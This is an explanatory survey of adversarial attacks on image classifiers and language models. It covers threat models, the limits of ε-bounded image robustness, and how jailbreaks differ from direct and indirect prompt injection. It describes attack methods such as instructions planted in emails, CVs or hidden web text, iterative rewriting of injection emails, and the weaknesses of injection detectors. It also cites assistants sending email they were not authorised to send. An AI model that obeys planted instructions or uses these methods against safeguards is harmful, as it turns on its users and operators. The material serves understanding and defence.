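# Adversarial attacks on vision models and language models: threat models and real-world exploitation

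## What are adversarial attacks and threat models?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model misbehave by exploiting the way it learned from data. A seller might doctor a photograph so that an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, labels a banned product as something harmless. A stranger might put an instruction in an email so that a language model carries it out while summarising the recipient's inbox. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the study of such attacks to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters that researchers demonstrated in 2004, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

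### Two meanings of "adversarial example"

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts the broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The input itself doesn't have to be special, but an adversary must have supplied it.

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a classifier labelled correctly, altered the pixels so slightly that a person would typically see no difference, and got different labels. They coined the term "adversarial example", which much of the later literature used narrowly to mean a slightly altered copy of an input the model handles correctly. To make "slightly" precise, researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change they allow the attacker under some mathematical distance.

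The choice between the two definitions affects what defenders test. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who stream pay-per-view boxing matches and try to get past automatic copyright matching by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Viewers notice the alteration but tolerate it because they want the stream to stay up. Image spam fits the narrow definition even less, because the spammer composes the whole picture and there is no correctly handled original from which to measure a distance. Both are adversarial examples only in the broad sense. A filter that withstands every change smaller than ε may stop neither, and a count of real attacks under the narrow definition will omit both, along with most of what spammers have done for decades.

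### Attacks by prompt

A language model inside a product receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and often documents that the software has fetched, all in a single stream. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these products' weaknesses to the lack of separation between instructions and data. They liken it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rejects treating the two as equivalent. It describes language-model systems as "inherently confusable" and warns that no product can remove the risk entirely.

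In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past a system's safeguards and obtain output it would normally refuse to give, such as help with a violent crime. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) points out that it is often hard to name a victim. A user who extracts a phishing message and sends it harms whoever falls for it, but there is no obvious victim when a user extracts hate speech and reads it alone.

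A direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it targets the application built around the model. The user's text overrides the instructions of the business that runs the service, and that business is usually the one harmed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, includes the cases of a support bot that ends up recommending a competitor and a translation tool that outputs computer code.

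In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document for a model to read while working for someone else. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the application, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that the person harmed is often the model's own user. The potential harm is greater when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools to act as well as answer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists hijacked tasks, stolen data and unauthorised actions among the possible results.

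People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that writers said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and two years later *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) still found the terms used as synonyms. Specialists also disagree about borderline cases. *SoK* reserves "jailbreak" for attacks on the model's own safety training, and treats a user who breaks only the application's rules as an injector. *The Promptware Kill Chain* counts both kinds of attack as jailbreaking, and reserves "injection" for the step that gets the attacker's text in front of the model. Under those definitions, a planted email can be an injection that delivers a jailbreak. When either term appears in a headline, it helps to ask who wrote the malicious text and whom the model was working for.

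Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections act on a trained model in use, whereas in poisoning the attacker tampers with the model's training. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) nevertheless groups jailbreaks and poisoning together.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and what limits them. Calling a system "robust" means little without one, because almost every system withstands a weak enough attacker but fails against one who can do anything. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses the customary division into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

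Attackers' goals follow the traditional categories of computer security. An attack on integrity produces wrong outputs that suit the attacker, an attack on availability makes the system useless to other people, and an attack on confidentiality extracts secrets such as training data. For models that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, as jailbreaks do. An attack is targeted if the attacker needs the model to label a picture of a cat "dog", for example, and untargeted if any label except "cat" will do. Untargeted attacks are usually easier.

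Knowledge is what the attacker has seen or can find out. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's internals, including the values set in training, and can calculate how to change each pixel to push the output towards an error. This is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst case. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and perhaps see outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. They might know the model's design, for example, but not its trained values.

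Capability is what the attacker can alter or submit. For images, Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how freely they can choose the input, from those who must hide every change to those who may submit anything. Capability also includes querying the model. Some services return a confidence score, which shows the attacker whether the last change helped, while others return only the final label. Every attacker also has a query budget, the number of inputs they can submit before they are blocked or run out of money. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Whether that is a small number depends on the target. A customer of a cloud service might send a thousand images in an afternoon, but a traveller at an automated passport gate gets only a handful of tries.

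An attacker who can make only a few queries to the target can use a transfer attack, which means preparing the input on a stand-in model that they can inspect fully, then using it on the target, which they cannot. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. Success depends partly on how vulnerable the target is to begin with and partly on how complex the stand-in is. Attacks also transfer between language models, where text that defeats a model with public internals sometimes defeats a closed commercial one.

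A clear threat model can be short, as in the benchmark by Maple and colleagues. The attacker submits one prompt, sees the reply, and has no access to the model's internals or system prompt. The threat model excludes multi-turn conversations, images and tools, so a good score doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who keeps talking to it.

### One shop, two threat models

Suppose an online marketplace runs two models. One is a photo filter that rejects pictures of banned goods. The other is an email assistant that reads customers' messages for the staff, looks up orders, drafts replies and can issue refunds.

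The filter's attacker is a seller of counterfeit handbags. Their goal is untargeted, since any verdict except "banned" will do, but buyers must still recognise the bag, so a plain grey square won't work. Their knowledge is limited to seeing "accepted" or "rejected", though they might guess that the shop built its filter on a public model and practise on that. Their capability includes control over the angle, lighting, cropping and everything else in the frame, but they have only so many uploads before the shop suspends the account. They have no reason to be subtle, because nobody will compare the photograph with an untouched original. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar attacker, the "content troll", who makes large and obvious changes to get objectionable material onto a social network. If a human moderator also checks new listings, the seller needs system-level success, which means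 getting past the whole product's checks as well as the model.

Anyone who can send an email could attack the assistant. The attack is targeted, because the attacker wants a particular refund or a particular customer's address and gains nothing from a garbled reply. They know less than the seller does. They do not know the shop's instructions to the model, may not know which tools it has, and see no output unless a reply arrives. They directly control only the text of their own messages, but the assistant's tools let them do more. The NCSC advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. An assistant that can only draft replies could at worst produce a bad draft, which staff may catch, but one connected to the refund tool may let the attacker spend the shop's money.

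Whether a prompt injection is direct or indirect depends on the attacker's role. Because the assistant works for the shop's staff, a malicious email from outside is an indirect injection. If the shop offered the same model to customers in a chat window, a customer who typed the same words would be making a direct injection.

### Four grades of evidence

An attack that succeeds in a test can work under the conditions of that test. Whether anyone has used it, or lost anything by it, takes different evidence, and the evidence comes in four grades:

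- Shown in a laboratory. Maple and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to eight models with publicly available weights and saw the share of unsafe responses rise from 11.08% to 18.65%. The testers wrote every prompt.
- Shown on a deployed product. Researchers built an imitation of the model in ProofPoint's email protection system and used what they learned to evade the real one. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a demonstration that did not lead to attacks in the wild.
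- Attempted by real attackers. In the second half of 2020 the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification, some of them with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. The figure counts attempts, and does not reveal how many got through.
- Confirmed harm. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man got fake driver's licences past ID.me, using wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The sum is for the whole scheme, so the share that depended on fooling the face check is unknown.

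Masks and wigs are adversarial examples only in the broad sense. On the narrow definition the last two entries would be empty.

News reports often confuse published attacks, disclosed flaws and incidents. A published attack is a method, with results on certain models under stated conditions. Researchers usually measure it by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which it achieves its goal. A disclosed flaw is a weakness in one product that someone has demonstrated and made known, often to the vendor first, who may fix it before criminals exploit it. An incident is an event with a date, an attacker and usually someone affected. Many flaws never lead to an incident, and some incidents, such as the one involving the man with the wigs, do not depend on published research.

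Even careful sources blur the line between research demonstrations and real-world incidents. The introduction to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists cases in which altered images "have caused" stop signs to be misclassified as speed limit signs and people in glasses to be misidentified as someone else, which sounds like a record of accidents. Later, the same document attributes road-sign stickers and printed eyeglass frames to research teams.

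An attack's success rate does not measure its risk. Maple and colleagues define "risk" as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity, and testers who attack every time learn nothing about how often anyone else would. That likelihood depends partly on whether anyone wants to carry out the attack and partly on feasibility, meaning how easily they could do so given the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A lack of reported incidents is also weak evidence of low risk, because some attacks leave little to report. If a photograph of a counterfeit handbag gets past a shop's filter, it looks like any other accepted photograph in the shop's records.

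## What does the usual threat model for adversarial images assume?

Most research on fooling image classifiers shares one threat model. The attacker receives a picture they did not choose, normally one that the model labels correctly, and may change it only slightly. They succeed if the model then mislabels it. Gilmer and colleagues call these the standard rules and counted well over fifty defence papers that follow them, many without stating them clearly.

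### The standard rules

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs that researchers use for testing, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value apiece. That makes 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The attacker may add something to every number, and looks for the addition that hurts the model most:

δₘₐₓ = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < ε

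Here x is the original picture and y is its correct label. The change, δ, lists the amount to add to each number in x. L is the loss, a score that rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. "Arg max" means "the choice that makes this largest". ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the limit on that size.

The value of p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, size is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 8 lets the attacker shift all 3,072 numbers by up to 8 levels each. Researchers write this budget as 8/255, a fraction of the full range. With p = 2, size is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With p = 0, size is the count of changed numbers, however large each change is.

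The model's score is its average error under these changes:

error = E[ 1{ f(x + δₘₐₓ) ≠ y } ]

f is the label that the model gives. The term 1{…} equals 1 when that label is wrong and 0 when it is right, and E is the average over pictures drawn at random from the data. Most papers report the other side of the same number, robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. The measure takes the worst change for each picture but only an average over pictures, so a model with 75% robust accuracy fails on one picture in four and guarantees nothing about any particular one.

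In general, nobody can compute δₘₐₓ exactly in a reasonable time, so testers run the best attacks they have. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where those failed. Better attacks often have succeeded. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from a single conference under the threat model specified for each, and broke six completely and a seventh in part. The usual test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

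The rules also make assumptions that the formula leaves out. The attacker can edit the pixels directly in the image file before it reaches the model. The defender moves first and must withstand any attack later designed against that particular model. Testers also usually give the attacker white-box access. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend this with an old principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

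### What the distance misses

The attacker's budget, ε, limits changes to an image so that they go unnoticed. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) point out that this implies a human inspects each image before the classifier receives it. ε is meant to approximate what that person could see, but it is a poor approximation.

Shifting a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel (0) white (255) and every white pixel black. A person sees the same stripes. Measured with p = ∞, the change is 255 levels, about 32 times a budget of 8. No picture of that size is farther from the original, for any p. The change is smaller for ordinary photographs, which have softer edges, but Gilmer and colleagues note that a one-pixel shift is a large change for most images under any of these distances.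 Slight rotations have the same effect, according to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022).

Sen and colleagues tested the idea on 42 people, who looked at pictures of a panda, a macaw and a cat and turned up the strength of a change until they could just see it. One trial changed 288 red values scattered over the cat picture, and another changed 288 red values around the cat's eyes. At equal strength, these two changes have the same size for every p, so if eyesight followed any of these distances, people would have noticed both at the same strength. The median strength at which they noticed the change was 62 levels for the scattered dots and 37 for the eyes. The study used only three pictures, but one clear exception is enough to disprove a rule that is supposed to hold for all pictures. The same researchers surveyed 32 papers and found that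 27 used these distances, half of those because earlier papers had.

The usual budget of 8/255 can also allow changes that alter what a person sees in a picture. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on their most robust CIFAR-10 model with this budget, then showed people the pictures that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that about one attacked picture in ten no longer fits its original label, such as a "horse" that no longer looked like one. When a model gives such a picture a new label, the benchmark records a failure, even though a person would also have changed the label.

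One possible fix is a better measure of the distance between images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a neural network trained on images, and its scores track what people notice fairly well. Gilmer and colleagues had already noted that such measures rely on the same kind of system whose reliability is in question.

### Five kinds of constraint

Even with a better measure of how much an image has changed, the threat model would still assume that attackers need to hide their changes. Gilmer and colleagues sorted the constraints that real attackers face into five kinds, from the tightest to the loosest.

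The standard rules are meant to capture indistinguishable changes, in which the attacker alters a picture they did not choose and a person comparing the two versions must see no difference.

A content-preserving change also starts from a given picture, but it can be as obvious as the attacker likes as long as the subject stays recognizable. The pirates in the previous section who stream boxing matches can make this kind of change, since their viewers only need to be able to follow the match. So can a harasser who wants to get compromising photographs of a particular person past a social network's automatic filter, since the photographs only need to still show that person clearly.

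With a non-suspicious input, the attacker has no original to start from and may submit anything that would seem genuine to a person. For example, a group of people might be banned from a building where cameras check every face against a list and guards watch for odd behaviour but don't know the banned faces. Any member of the group may wear any disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face. Another example is a sound that triggers a voice assistant but seems innocent to people in the room, though Gilmer and colleagues admit that this example holds only if somebody is listening and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud.

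A content-constrained input must carry a payload. Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to do its damage after it passes the detector. The content troll of the previous section has more freedom than the harasser, because the troll can try a different picture if one fails.

An unconstrained input can be anything. For example, a thief who holds a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can show it masks, photographs or models for as long as the phone allows. The thief has to make these as physical objects, but they don't have to look natural because nobody is watching.

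In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and they could not find a compelling one. Subtlety often helps because it gives the attacker deniability, and an attack that people overlook may keep working for longer. But an attacker who cannot make a subtle change can make a visible one or start from another picture. Sen and colleagues concede about their own experiment that an inspector in real life may never have seen the original. A visible change may then pass as well as an invisible one.

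Two years later, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) came to the same view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after examining a deployed machine-learning product with millions of users, to which they had full access. They concluded that most of the attackers who mattered could not make small changes to the model's input, and did not have to limit themselves to small changes anyway. Cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop.

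### The stop sign and the checkpoint

Papers on small changes to images usually justify the work with a story about danger, most often one about a stop sign. An attacker alters the sign so slightly that people see nothing wrong, and a self-driving car fails to stop. Gilmer and colleagues answer that someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can knock the sign over. Putting a bag over it would also work. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle alteration takes expertise and a lot of effort to design and may not work on the model in the car.

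The argument also concerns the defender. A self-driving car has to cope, whether or not anyone is attacking it, with signs blown down in storms, junctions that lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Once its designers have made it safe at a junction with no visible sign, they have dealt with much of the threat from an altered sign. A classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often would be a doubtful improvement.

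A doctored sign might stay up for months, whereas a fallen sign also alerts human drivers and the road authority. Gilmer and colleagues grant that subtlety would sometimes strengthen the attack. That gives attackers a reason to be discreet, which is much weaker than a need to keep their changes below ε. The best-known doctored signs in the research literature carried plainly visible stickers. Carlini and colleagues, who defend research on small changes, also doubt the scenario because few people stand to make money by crashing self-driving cars.

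The other favourite example is face recognition. Suppose an attacker wears the printed spectacle frames from the previous section to pass for somebody else at a checkpoint that admits only people on a list. If there is a guard, the attacker has to fool the guard as well, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that the attacker would then choose a good prosthetic disguise, which works on both, over spectacles that work only on the machine. The guard may well be able to compare the visitor with the matched photograph on a screen. If the guard does not compare them, or there is no guard, the attacker has no need to keep the change small.

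The same reasoning undermines some lesser examples. A driver who alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it will still be caught if a person reviews the photograph, so a spray that makes the plate unreadable in any photograph would work better. A forger who gets a cash machine to read a larger sum than the cheque shows has only made it easier for a bank clerk to spot the mismatch. In each case the attacker has a practical goal, and fooling a model with a tiny change to the image is an inefficient way to reach it.

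### The case for a narrow test

Carlini and colleagues wrote the main reply, in which they concede most of the criticism. They call the standard threat model "highly limited" and agree that it does not match real threats well. Ian Goodfellow, a pioneer of research on adversarial examples, co-wrote both papers. The reply's authors still defend the rules as a useful test. Everyone can agree on whether a change is smaller than ε, so other people can refute a false claim that a model withstands such changes. "Robust against non-suspicious inputs" is closer to what a customer wants, but no formula determines which inputs are suspicious.

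They add that a model that fails the test will "almost certainly" also fail against more realistic attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe withstanding small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

In 2018 the best defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had survived many attempts to break it under the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background around each digit, without trying to hide the change, and the defended model got every picture wrong. Drawing a single line across the picture also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

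The condition is necessary if the attacker can do everything the tester can, but may not be for a weaker attacker. The handbag seller from the previous section uploads image files, so they could make any small change to the pixels as well as photograph the bag again. But someone who holds an object up to a camera cannot set pixel values, and Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers are usually in this position. The attacker's knowledge of the model matters too, because the tester normally sees the model's internals and the seller does not. A model that fails the white-box test has a weakness, but a given attacker may not be able to exploit it.

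Besides security, Carlini and colleagues give the search for rare failures as a reason for the research. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. They also see robustness as a measure of how far machine vision is from human vision, since changes that people ignore can make an otherwise excellent classifier perform worse than random guessing.

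In this second line of work, Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all possible pictures that a network assigns to a given label with at least 90% confidence. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, each set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a single class vary in only 10 to 20. The set for "cat" therefore fills nearly the whole space of pictures, though most of it looks like noise to people, and every photograph of a dog is close to some picture that the network confidently labels "cat". Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension. This correlation supports a geometric explanation of why small changes to an image can fool a network, but does not prove it.

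Passing the test does not show that a network sees as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four leading robust classifiers and generated 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier, on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another, matched a given person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's at least 85% of the time. The pictures were designed to be hard, but even 17 other robust models that were not used to make them agreed with people only 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between one person and another.

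According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two co-authors proposed limiting attacks to small changes in 2014 as a toy problem. A slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat, so a computer can grade the answers without human help. They hoped that whatever solved the toy problem would also solve harder ones. In practice, the best solutions train directly for the score and do not seem to carry over to other threat models. Rando and colleagues still think such problems are useful. They think researchers should state in their papers whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that a field that cannot solve precisely defined problems has little hope of solving vague ones.

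### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

The toy problem remains unsolved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 186 defended models from RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard. The scores below are for the most robust model on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

| Dataset and budget (p = ∞) | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best undefended model, unaltered pictures |
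|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

In 2018 the strongest CIFAR-10 defence that Athalye and colleagues tested resisted attack on 47% of pictures at about the same budget. It used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers, and this is still the leading method. Defences have improved since then, but most of the progress came some time ago. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes the leaderboard as having plateaued, and Bunzel found no model on it newer than 2024. Another family of defences comes with a mathematical proof that no change below ε can alter the label. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, concludes that these defences are still a long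 way from wide use.

The CIFAR-10 figure looks a little better when compared with a realistic maximum than with 100%. If about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer match their labels, a model can be expected to reach only about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human performance at about 90% too, and predicted that ever larger models would level off there. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips.

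The last two columns of the table show that defended models are less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the most robust model gets 21% of unaltered photographs wrong, against 9% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from comparing different designs, but Bunzel still found that defended ImageNet models were an average of 8.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended ones of the same design. This makes them weaker against what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Users of a phone app that recognises hot dogs did roughly this for fun, and found that it accepted a traffic cone.

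Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. He also argued that designers should weigh accuracy with and without an attack by how often they expect one. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers who followed the standard rules. A photo filter at a marketplace with many counterfeiters might receive that share of its inputs from attackers, but they would be unlikely to follow those rules.

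Chatbots that accept pictures share this weakness. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples of a transfer attack in which GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, queried through their ordinary web pages, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. The attack can therefore work on deployed products, but chosen examples don't show how often it does. Adversarial training helps somewhat here too. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), models with an adversarially trained image-reading component identified the main object in attacked pictures with 10–12% higher accuracy than the nearest alternatives, at a budget of 16/255.

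## How do the threat models for attacks by prompt differ?

Under the standard rules for adversarial images, the attacker is given an image and may change it only within a set limit. Attacks by prompt usually have neither constraint, and researchers distinguish them by who writes the malicious text. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language models that companies run as online services, observes that jailbreak research assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, while prompt injection research assumes a malicious third party and an innocent user. Most other differences between the two threat models follow from this difference in who is assumed to be malicious.

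### The user as attacker

In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the whole message, reads the reply, and can reword the message and try again. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes the usual access, in which the attacker sees the text of each answer but nothing inside the model. That study allows only one message per attack, on the grounds that any attack that works under this limit also works for attackers with more freedom.

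Real users can also send the same message twice. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it later. If a prompt works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A prompt that works one time in a hundred has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites research in which repeated sampling exposed substantially more harmful behaviour than a single answer did. The attacker's patience and money limit the number of tries, and the provider may also filter messages or suspend the account.

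Those limits disappear if the developer has published the model's weights, the values set in training. Rando and colleagues note in *Position* that an attacker can then retrain the model or cut parts out of it. The standard rules for attacks on images don't allow this, since anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it. But a jailbreaker doesn't mind damaging the model's other abilities as long as the model still gives the forbidden answer.

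The harm mostly falls on people outside the conversation, such as whoever receives the phishing message. The user got what they wanted and won't report it, so detection is largely up to the provider. Checking the user's identity does not help much. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes the problem as an authorised user making a request that the system should never grant to anyone.

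### A third party as attacker

In an indirect injection, the attacker writes text that a model later reads. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes what such an attacker can and can't do. The attacker has an ordinary role, such as a vendor or a buyer on a marketplace, and can plant text beforehand, but only where people in that role normally write. They can't alter the user's request, watch the model reason or read other people's records. They can guess what kinds of decision their text might feed into, but don't know the exact task.

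An attack's success therefore depends partly on luck. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on how the company takes on new employees. A user who asked for something else might have been safe. Zhang and colleagues pair each attack with a task that leads the model to the planted text, so their success rates don't account for the chance that the model never reaches it.

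The attacker does not have to query the target, and may never learn whether the attack worked unless money or data arrives, but can still rehearse on their own assistant. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) measured how much rehearsal helps against an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had authorised the assistant only to read and summarise, and the attack succeeded if it sent an email anyway. Unrefined emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. When a second copy of the model rewrote the emails after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

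The researchers also sent the best of these emails, unchanged, to assistants running on other models. The emails succeeded 63.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 92.6% against Gemini 3 Pro. This transfer attack shows that an attacker who gets no feedback from the victim's assistant can make up for much of that by practising on another one. However, the researchers let the attacking model read the assistant's standing instructions, which an outsider may not be able to see.

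The table compares the two threat models with the standard one for images.

| | Adversarial images (standard rules) | Jailbreaks | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can alter the image file | The user | A third party who writes something the model will read |
| Victim | Whoever relies on the label | People outside the conversation, and sometimes nobody identifiable | The user, or the organisation the model works for |
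| Access | Usually full knowledge of the model in tests | The whole prompt, and the weights too if they are public | One email, page or document, with no need to query the target |
| Constraint | Stay within ε of a given picture | None on wording; filters, cost and account bans | The model must read the text during a suitable task; people or filters may notice it |
| Feedback | The exact effect of each pixel change in white-box tests | Every reply | Often none |
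| What counts as success | A wrong label, which a computer can check | A reply with usable forbidden content, which someone must judge | An action or decision the attacker had no authority over, which often appears in the logs |
| What the attacker gains | An error that suits them, such as a banned item getting past a filter | Help the model would normally refuse | Data, money or a favourable decision |
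| What a fix would require | The right label for every change smaller than ε | Refusing forbidden requests in any wording while still answering legitimate ones | Enforcing who may decide what, or limiting what a deceived model can do |

### Why there is usually no original to stay close to

Rando and colleagues explain that for images, the limit on pixel changes, ε, is a proxy for keeping the right answer the same. Jailbreaks don't need this proxy, because if a model should never give instructions for a certain weapon, giving them is a failure whatever the user typed. There is also no innocent version of the prompt that the attacker must stay near, so there is nothing from which to measure ε. Without a limit, some successful prompts are trivial. For example, a user can paste in harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness. Rando and colleagues find no agreed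 standard for which prompts should count.

Attackers sometimes make an indirect injection by altering existing text. OpenAI says early attacks could be as simple as adding instructions to a Wikipedia article. But attackers often write the whole email or web page themselves, and when they do edit existing text, keeping the change small helps them only if an editor is watching.

An attacker has reason to hide an instruction when a person might see the same material as the model. For example, a job candidate might plant an instruction in a CV as invisible text, because a recruiter may open the CV after a model has scored it. Fortune (2025) describes the same trick on web pages, where a browsing agent reads words that its user cannot see. The hidden change need not be small, since a paragraph of white text on a white page adds hundreds of characters to the model's input without changing what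 the recruiter sees. If an agent works unattended, the attacker may not need to hide anything.

Other attackers hide by sounding normal. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, a buyer disputes a damaged purchase, and the platform's order record shows an authorised refund of $899.99. The buyer claims in the evidence that the authorised total is $1,074.99. To a member of staff, this would look like a common case of a customer asking for too much money.

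Automatic filters also struggle to detect this sort of text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authority that the user had not granted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. The test was hard because the detectors were given only the emails and not what the user had allowed, but many filters in real products have the same limitation. Stricter filters can also raise false alarms. Akinrele and Gowda cite research in which detectors flagged harmless messages for containing words such as "ignore" or "system", and in their own tests the best detector varied by setting.

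### Instructions and data in one stream

Planted text can work because of the single stream described in the first section. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the model's response to it as

F(p ‖ d)

where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data, and ‖ means joining one piece of text to the end of another. For an assistant that fixes software bugs, p tells the model to inspect a bug report and repair the fault, and d is the report. If the person who filed the report adds an order of their own, the model receives two orders in a row.

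Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which separates the command from the user's text. The NCSC's position, as of December 2025, is that language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, explains that a model has no separate categories for instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Training a model to favour instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

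Developers try to rank the sources, and *SoK* summarises the order that several vendors use. Rules set by the company that trained the model come first, then the system prompt, then the developer's instructions, then the user's message. Web pages, uploaded files and tool output have no authority, however official they sound. A jailbreak attacks the top of this ranking, while an injection attacks something below it. Zhou and colleagues count five boundaries between parties who don't trust each other in a typical online model service. The boundary separating developer, user and outside content is the only one that the system doesn't enforce at any point.

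Instead, the model has to learn to follow the ranking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models do. Models receive text inside labels that mark its source, such as the user or a tool. The researchers put identical passages inside different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. They then labelled real users' messages as tool output. If the label had determined how the models represented the text, the classifier's score for "user" should have dropped to about zero. Across four models, it stayed between 76% and 88%.

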